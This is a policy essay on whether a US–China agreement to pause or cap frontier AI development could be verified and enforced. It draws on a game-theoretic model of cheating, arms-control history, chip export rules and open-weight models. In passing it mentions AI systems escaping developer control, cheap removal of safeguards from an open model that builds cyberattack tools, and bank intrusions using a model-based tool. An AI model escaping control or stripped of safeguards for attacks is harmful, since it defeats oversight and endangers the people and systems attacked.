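Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and T is about twice the original lead, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. In the main scenario, a six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. The scenario's diffusion share of 81 per cent is derived from its other assumptions, not measured.

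Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then supposes that both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. If it complied for a year first, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

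The agreement holds only if neither country gains by cheating and both are willing to pay for monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. If the rival discovers the advance in time, the result is a race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, which is the gain from restraint over a race. In the main scenario, the cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating, even though neither has improved its models.

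| Change to the main scenario | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Governments need two months to restart after discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

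These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence to guide the values chosen for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The direction of the result is more secure, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing while the models stay the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prompted the study with its plan for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. The result weighs against that plan, because a five-year pause is far longer than any period in the table.

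Gan's model favours an agreement by requiring only that cheating be unprofitable on average. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough for that, but it leaves a country that cheats anyway with a 68 per cent chance of success. A cautious government would want better odds, but on Gan's figures even a 50 per cent chance of discovery would cost slightly more than either country would pay, from the first day. Gan also leaves out what inspectors might learn about a country's secrets, the drawback that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive.

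In another respect, the model may overstate the risk to the leader. It counts the follower overtaking the frozen models as a strategic defeat for the leader. But in the main scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause and then restarted would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could do something decisive with it.

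### The pace of negotiation

Governments would also have to reach an agreement before its terms went out of date. Experts worked for two decades to develop verification for the nuclear test ban. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI progress for the evaluation organisation METR using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, most of them in software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold during a year of talks.

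The trend seems to be fairly robust as a measure of performance on METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. It is less clear whether the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks inside those companies, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening.

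If Naam is right, negotiators have longer than METR's figures suggest. But even if horizons took three years to double, ten times as long as METR found, they would still grow about a hundredfold in two decades. A stronger objection is that the test ban's two decades are a poor guide to how fast specialists could work for governments that wanted an agreement, because its experts began work long before governments were ready to ban all tests. Much of the delay was political, and AI diplomacy could be delayed in the same way.

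### What could keep a limit effective

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and to 10²⁴ after a little over four years to hold capability steady. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the threshold would have to reach 10²⁴ in two years. A treaty could include a schedule of cuts so that governments did not have to negotiate each one, but estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from twofold to 60-fold, so nobody knows what the schedule should be. Lowering the threshold works for sites under inspection but does little about hidden sites, where a lower threshold is harder to enforce.

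Pachocki proposes limiting the result of training. Developers would agree not to cross a set level of loss, along with limits on other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. A more efficient algorithm would bring a developer to the limit sooner, but not past it. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent pace, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

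In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. But he cautions that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss also misses the gains from reasoning. Companies measure loss on different texts, so a rival government would have to test the model on agreed material, and that test would need the same secrecy as any other model test. A limit on results could cover distilled models too, if inspectors tested the finished model and not just the version produced by the first stage of training.

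A cap on the total number of chips would deal with training spread over many sites and limit how much reasoning AI models could do. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time changes only because computing power grows during the pause, so a constant stock of chips would keep it the same. If governments tracked every new chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten think they could, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Barnett would start before any agreement, by requiring location trackers in new chips and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. However, a cap would also burden businesses and hospitals, which would have to manage with the existing supply.

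Fewer chips would slow research into better algorithms but not stop it, so Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research itself to hold AI back for more than a few months. These restrictions would target more efficient algorithms and better methods of training across sites, which a chip cap only partly limits. To check compliance, inspectors would have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. They would also need to be sure that the rival had no secret state programme, which might mean visiting classified laboratories. Few people can advance the frontier at present, so a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed, but this scarcity will no longer help inspectors once AI systems can do the research.

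Past algorithmic progress came mostly from a few ideas. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the move to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms. Inspectors might therefore have fewer discoveries to look for, but a single one they missed could undo years of restraint, and nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread.

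Inspectors would also have to see what companies most want to hide. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators study how much AI was speeding up its research. The published version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers. Anthropic would be especially reluctant to show that evidence to inspectors from a rival state.

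A short agreement would avoid some of these difficulties. In Gan's main scenario, a mutual pause of just under 12 months would end before a cheating follower could catch up, even if nobody noticed the cheating. Gan assumes that a cheating leader would also need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. In the model, a 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent.

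Those percentages are based on the assumptions that the technology is very dangerous and that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. If the other country goes on to reach it too, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for a race. Much of the benefit then depends on whether the follower also learns to make its systems safer. The pause would also have to be shorter if the follower were closer behind. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

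## Cheating and enforcement in past arms control

Detecting a violation in time does little good if nobody acts on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps that restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement, and military steps that go beyond restoring it.

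In a 1961 article (revisited in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*), Iklé warned that merely restoring the military balance after a violation is a weak deterrent. A state that cheats gains if it escapes punishment, and if it is caught, it may be no worse off than without a treaty. The injured state therefore has to threaten something worse, and be willing to accept higher defence spending and the risk of a new arms race.

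A simple formula shows how much the response matters. Suppose a state gains G from a violation that goes unpunished and loses L from one that its rival punishes. If d is the chance of detection and r the chance that the rival acts on what it detects, cheating does not pay when

d × r × L > (1 − d × r) × G

If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but governments act on only 30 per cent of those, the penalty must be at least 2.7 times the gain to deter cheating. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty only to 2.3 times the gain. If governments instead acted on 90 per cent of the violations they detected, a penalty a quarter the size of the gain would be enough.

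### Why sceptics expect no response

Dodge and Hochberg think r is close to zero when a democracy has to punish the cheating. Dodge (2026) gives the reasons in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. A government that accuses its treaty partner of cheating admits that its agreement has failed. It has to tell voters they are less safe and ask them for more defence spending, and it may destroy what remains of the treaty. So it delays, while its own laws keep it in compliance.

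Both works draw on *House of Cards* (1992), in which the strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. His "arms control paradox" is that the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, so they can reach agreements only when they don't need them.

David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it and their weapons serve that goal. He is willing to talk to both countries but not to treat the talks as a negotiation. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American officials hoped it would remove Moscow's reason to build large offensive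 forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came afterwards.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the same treaty to argue that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. If so, the signatories need not share a goal, as long as each has its own reason to sign. Gray's paradox is also hard to test, because whenever an agreement works, a defender of the paradox can say that relations must have been good enough to make the agreement unnecessary.

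### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany began violating it almost immediately. German companies moved arms production abroad, and the army called its tanks tractors. Allied inspectors had nearly unlimited access in the first years, and their governments knew about many of the violations. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, whom Dodge quotes, wrote that inspection "was never enforced" after 1925 because the other powers had no general will to enforce it.

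Hitler rearmed openly after 1933. Britain responded in 1935 with a naval agreement that permitted a much larger German fleet, and Germany broke that too. It announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced 41,700. A senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the agreement said the main safeguard against such violations was the signatories' good faith. The Admiralty fully accepted its mistake about the ship's size only when it received a Soviet estimate, 17 months after the Royal Navy had sunk the *Bismarck*.

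Dodge concludes that better inspections cannot make up for a lack of political will. The record on land supports this, since governments knew what was happening and did nothing. The Treaty of Versailles still kept the German army small for more than a decade, but the Allies did not use that time. The treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI because the victors imposed it on a country that wanted to escape it, whereas the United States and China would each have to see some benefit in an agreement before signing.

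### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system, which is one reason states could violate it, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons.

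In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for about 15 years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

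The United States and Britain responded with private pressure and then a joint process with Russia meant to bring it into full compliance. The process lapsed without opening Russia's military laboratories to visits. Western leaders had wanted first Mikhail Gorbachev and then Yeltsin to succeed, and did not want to humiliate them. Iklé had foreseen this problem, writing that an injured state may value other policies more than punishing a violation.

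The Biological Weapons Convention did not protect anyone from the Soviet programme. It may have discouraged other countries from starting their own, but biological weapons are also hard to use in war, so the treaty's contribution is unclear. The Soviet programme is the sceptics' best case because a closed state cheated on a huge scale inside a civilian industry while its main rival complied, and it faced almost no penalty when the truth came out. But the West lacked proof for most of that time, so the case shows the effects of missing inspections as much as those of weak punishment.

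### The INF Treaty and New START

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, so when Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to find it.

Washington privately raised Russia's suspected violation of the INF Treaty for at least a year before making the accusation public in 2014. Dodge points out that it took another two years to convene the treaty's commission for such disputes. Russia denied everything and expanded the missile programme, while the United States continued to comply until it withdrew in 2019. Russia did not face a military response of the kind Iklé called restorative until 2024, ten years after the public accusation, when Germany agreed to host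 American missiles of similar range.

This case strongly supports the claim that democracies are slow to punish cheating. But the treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for more than two decades, so the case does not support Gray's stronger claim that arms control never works.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the Senate was considering the treaty, the State Department said the United States could answer Russian cheating by loading more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Dodge notes that the United States never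 did so.

*No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reported that both governments said they still kept to the numerical limits after 2023, although President Trump said Russia had "grossly violated" the treaty. In reply to such assurances, Dodge argues that evidence of cheating is hard to find once inspections have stopped. The treaty ended because nobody replaced it. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump wanted an agreement that included China, which Beijing rejected.

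Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This shared aim does not limit any weapons.

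### Nuclear non-proliferation

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Three violations tested it most severely:

- **Iraq** had a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. They then dismantled it.
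- **North Korea** gave the IAEA a false account of its plutonium, which the agency's samples exposed in 1992. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to produce a deal in 1994, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- **Iran** concealed enrichment work that an exile group revealed in 2002. The UN imposed sanctions from 2006, and Iran accepted limits in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

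States did punish these violators, sometimes with great force. Punishment did not always restore compliance, but the treaty has probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and North Korea is the only one that built them after joining the treaty. American protection of allies also helped.

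In all three cases, powerful states punished weak ones, so the cases are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China cheated. Even against weak states, support for enforcement was uneven. Roberts found that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

### Agreements between enemies

Niall Ferguson sees the Cold War as a reason to negotiate sooner. He compares the present with the years around 1960, when Washington and Moscow relied on nuclear threats and nearly went to war over Cuba. They turned to arms control in the 1970s, and he wants the United States and China to reach that stage without going through a crisis first. He thinks such a crisis is closer than most experts assume, because if Beijing fears a crippling American cyberattack, it might move first to take control of Taiwan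 and its chip factories.

Ferguson himself says the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in nuclear forces. He expects China to be more willing to negotiate because it is weaker, but the Soviet Union was also behind when it refused a freeze in 1964. Fear may equally lead a weaker state to build faster. There is a better precedent for Ferguson's proposal that the United States and China keep the most capable models from spreading, because they would mostly be enforcing it against weaker parties.

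Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, challenge Gray's thesis more directly. They argue that states have reached agreements when relations were good and when they were bad, and that negotiators don't need to trust the other side to comply, only to believe that it sees some benefit. They count the INF Treaty as a product of bad relations, which is only partly right. The talks began in 1981 and collapsed in 1983, and the two sides signed only after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations. Even so, diplomats had worked out much of the problem before a deal was politically possible.

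Egel and Vaynman have stronger evidence that cheating need not end cooperation. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States discovered it in 1983 and declared it a violation in 1985, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. During those years the ABM Treaty stayed in force and the two countries concluded the INF Treaty. Dodge accepts these dates but argues that the violation went six years without effective punishment, and she attributes the admission to political change in Moscow. Her criticism is fair if arms control is meant to make a rival obey every clause, but if it is meant to reduce danger, it was worthwhile to tolerate one radar while removing thousands of missiles.

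A treaty can also be useful while one party is breaking it. The Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over members' territory, and Russia had been violating parts of it since at least 2010. The flights still gave the United States important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, which it could share with allies without exposing its spies. An AI agreement might provide similar information. But governments could tolerate Russia's violations because no single one changed the balance of power, whereas a hidden training run might.

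### Whether only closed states can cheat

Dodge argues that the separation of powers and relative openness of the United States make it nearly impossible for the country to cheat deliberately, while authoritarian governments face no such restraint. The history of biological weapons fits this claim well. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025), Christopher Ford adds that asking citizens to report on their own government works best in liberal democracies and worst in the regimes most likely to cheat. Whistleblower schemes for AI would therefore reveal more about the United States than about China.

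Germany is a difficult case for this argument because it was a parliamentary democracy when it began cheating in the 1920s. Dodge herself notes that almost all its politicians and industrialists supported the violations. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* exposed Germany's secret military aviation, and a German court later sent its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for revealing state secrets. A free press and independent courts help enforce a treaty only if enough of the country supports it. Americans who thought an AI limit unfair might sympathise with those who broke it.

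The US government can keep large military projects secret too. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. American AI companies are in one respect more secretive than their Chinese competitors, several of which publish their model weights. Employees, journalists or Congress might still expose an illegal American project, but Chinese officials could not be certain of hearing about it in time.

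An open society can also leave an agreement legally. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump cited Russian violations when he left the INF and Open Skies treaties. Public withdrawal is more honest than cheating and gives the other side time to respond. But Chinese negotiators who want a limit to last have reason to worry about American elections, as American negotiators do about Chinese secrecy.

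### Penalties for breaking an AI agreement

Penalizing a violation requires evidence that other governments find credible. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and Roberts thinks this damaged trust in later American accusations. Ford recalls the mistaken American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war and warns that officials come under political pressure both to find violations and to overlook them. Technical evidence of a kind both sides had agreed on beforehand would be harder to dismiss.

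More inspection is the mildest penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but as Baker and colleagues note, no member has ever done so. Governments may avoid it because it requires an open accusation. Extra inspections would be more credible if an alarm or a missing record triggered them automatically.

**Loss of chips** would hurt more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries outside it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes letting enforcers revoke the licences that chips need to run, or having chips deactivate themselves. The threat is credible because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply.

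For the same reason, the threat to withhold chips works much better against China than against the United States. China could retaliate by withholding gallium and germanium, which electronics manufacturers need and which it nearly monopolises. Washington also denies China many of its best chips already, and a penalty already in force cannot deter cheating. It would have to sell China more chips before it could threaten to cut them off. Dodge and Hochberg's policy of denying China as much as possible would leave Washington little more to threaten to withhold.

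*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would make chips easier to disable. Members would have 120 days to move them into monitored sites, which could be within 12 hours of an international airport. A state that expected to lose its chips soon after a violation would have little reason to attempt one. But the chips would be on its territory, so other states would need its cooperation, a remote switch or sabotage to disable them.

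Cutting off a violator's market access also hurts the country that does it, so its own exporters and consumers will press for an early end. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. The 2015 Iran deal tried to make sanctions more credible with a "snapback", which let one party restore UN sanctions without a new vote that another could veto. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model, but that treaty relies for enforcement on the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agreement between the two would need sanctions that each could impose alone, under rules accepted at the start.

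**Matching the breach** means the injured state stops complying as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building verification into chips, predicts that other states would respond this way. The threat is highly credible because the injured state would want to resume development anyway and would not need anyone's permission. It deters only a state that prefers the agreement to a race and expects its rival to catch up quickly. A government could strengthen the threat by keeping chips and researchers ready to resume development.

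Egel and Vaynman point out that matching a violation also tends to destroy the agreement, and they recommend writing responses into the treaty so that members can punish violations without leaving. If one country exceeded a compute cap, for example, the treaty could let the other exceed it by the same amount until inspectors confirmed that the first had stopped. This would work for a small overrun, but not for a secret project that had already produced a much more capable model.

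## Separate development and planning without agreement

Most sceptics who expect no enforceable agreement recommend unilateral planning, which means safety and security policy designed to work even if rivals agree to nothing. Many also expect bifurcated development, in which the United States and China each lead a largely separate system of chips, models, standards and rules.

Separate development and planning without agreement can each happen without the other. American and Soviet engineers built nuclear weapons in separate programmes, and their governments still agreed to limit them. A government can also protect its power grid against AI-driven attacks without a treaty while its companies keep selling chips to its rival. Signs that rival states' AI industries are separating are therefore only weak evidence that their governments cannot agree.

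### How far the two systems have separated

Separation has gone furthest in chips, largely because American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Data centres in Southeast Asia have since rented more and more computing power to Chinese customers, as Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

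American policy has loosened at times as well as tightened. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) let officials approve sales of certain chips case by case, after a laboratory had tested every shipment. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told exporters they need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November President Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them.

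The rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit applies to a single site or to several linked ones, and it covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies.

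The United States has, in effect, set a compute threshold for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training runs.

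Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot check or cap computing time, but the November rule depends on similar checks. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre will not tell them, the law presumes that the suppliers know of a prohibited use. This method relies on foreign data centres wanting American chips. A treaty could use it for rented chips, but it would not work for chips that China makes and runs at home.

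The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to change this. Restricted chips also reach Chinese developers despite the controls. Singh reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. The companies could have rented those chips abroad or obtained smuggled ones.

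Models cross the divide far more easily, mostly because Chinese developers publish their weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 per cent of American use in August 2026 on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many companies' models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The 60 per cent figure may overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, but it also leaves out companies that download a model and run it themselves.

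Both governments may restrict this trade. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the US government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October, and that the coding company Cursor, which had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told congressional investigators it might phase out Chinese models. As of mid-October, Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models, according to a joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

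Each country also leads an international grouping. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No G7 or EU member joined, The Business Times reported in *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. The European Union has joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure chip and AI supply chains, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

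These are not yet closed blocs. China has invited the European Union to join its organisation, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States, as UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Indonesia and Brazil are among the founding members listed in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). They are also among the five countries for which the November rule requires American chip licences, so each has reason to stay on good terms with both powers.

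Contacts between researchers have survived, with difficulty. In 2025 Chinese and Western scientists met in Singapore, and the organisers produced a list of research priorities for AI safety. No leading Chinese AI company attended, and American blacklists make it harder for some Chinese institutions to take part in conferences, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Dodge and Hochberg would go further and restrict the movement of skilled people.

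### Four strategies

Dodge and Hochberg want the separation to be as complete as possible. They would have the United States and its allies deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea every important input, including cloud access, software, chip designs and chips that have already been sold. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could extend it to ten. Enforcement is poor now. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would end up.

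This strategy assumes that controls slow China down more than they push it to build replacements. Recent evidence suggests that they do slow it. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next large model could slip into 2027, although it was already behind schedule. These are anonymous forecasts, and the delay may not last. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

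In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) agree that export controls have slowed China on balance, although they note that the shortage of chips led DeepSeek's researchers to use the ones they had more efficiently. They think the controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. If so, the value of the controls depends on what the United States does with the delay.

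**Frontier leadership.** Koonin believes capable AI is coming whatever any one country does, so he wants American and allied companies to stay ahead, under more supervision at home. Developers would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and accidents. Government examiners could read these in confidence, much as bank examiners read a bank's records, and could require a company to fix a problem before it became a crisis. Koonin also wants the government to protect critical infrastructure and learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems.

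His strategy assumes that democratic countries' developers are safer than their rivals, and that examiners can supervise them without slowing them much. He worries that a company could escape strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its models. The November rule makes moving abroad harder, because the company would still need American chips, and the US government now attaches conditions to those chips wherever they go. Nothing similar would stop a company from publishing its models' weights.

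**Coalition defence.** Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues accept that past arms control is a poor template for AI. According to Koonin, they propose that a coalition assess the threats from AI and develop countermeasures, in a partnership between governments and companies on a historic scale. The coalition would not need China's consent, but its members would have to share some of their most sensitive findings with one another.

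A state that develops AI without an agreement would also have to defend against whatever its rivals built. Defending against cyberattacks is plausible, because defenders can find and repair flaws with the same models attackers use. Protecting a population against an engineered pathogen takes much longer, since people need vaccines and hospitals as well as software. Nobody knows whether countermeasures would work against a highly capable AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

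**Deterrence by sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to disable any rival's AI project that comes close to achieving dominance, to deter one another from attempting it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threats range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this standoff already exists, and that states could make it more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities.

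A threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible only if attacking would be better than waiting. Suppose a state would lose 10 if its rival achieved dominance, and 4 from an attack and the retaliation that followed. It should attack only if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the project would otherwise succeed. If heavier retaliation raised that loss to 8, the threshold would be 80 per cent. AI has tended to improve in many steps, so a government may never be that confident.

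Sabotage also depends on good intelligence. A state has to find the right project, judge how advanced it is and strike before the developer copies the weights elsewhere. The argument that states cannot detect a forbidden training run therefore counts against sabotage too. Unlike a treaty inspector, an attacker can act on secret evidence without convincing anyone else. But developers who feared an attack would have good reason to hide their projects or spread them over many sites, which would make later verification harder.

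A further criticism is that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. The Cairo Review essay warns that uncertainty about who is close to human-level AI could lead either government to consider pre-emptive attacks on data centres. It adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed American companies were about to build human-level AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive even very advanced AI, the danger is somewhat smaller, because a state that kept its deterrent would have less reason to take such a risk.

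### Safety work that needs no treaty

A state benefits from protecting its model weights whatever its rivals do, because a thief gets an expensive model for almost nothing. Legal protection for weights is thin, so security depends mainly on the companies. The November rule removed an export control on weights that the government had never enforced, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

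Companies also have to stop rivals from copying a model through its answers, a practice called distillation. Zhou reported that in October 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which can expose a model's reasoning. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that such defences would mostly slow smaller updates to Chinese models, whereas limits on rented chips would slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the progress of its Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

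American security measures don't help when a developer publishes its model's weights. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. This has become a serious problem in cyber operations. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

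Infrastructure therefore needs protection soon after a dangerous ability first appears, even if the first developer keeps its model private. For example, within a few days in September and October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a freely available Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A treaty between governments might not have prevented this, since the tool and the model were already public.

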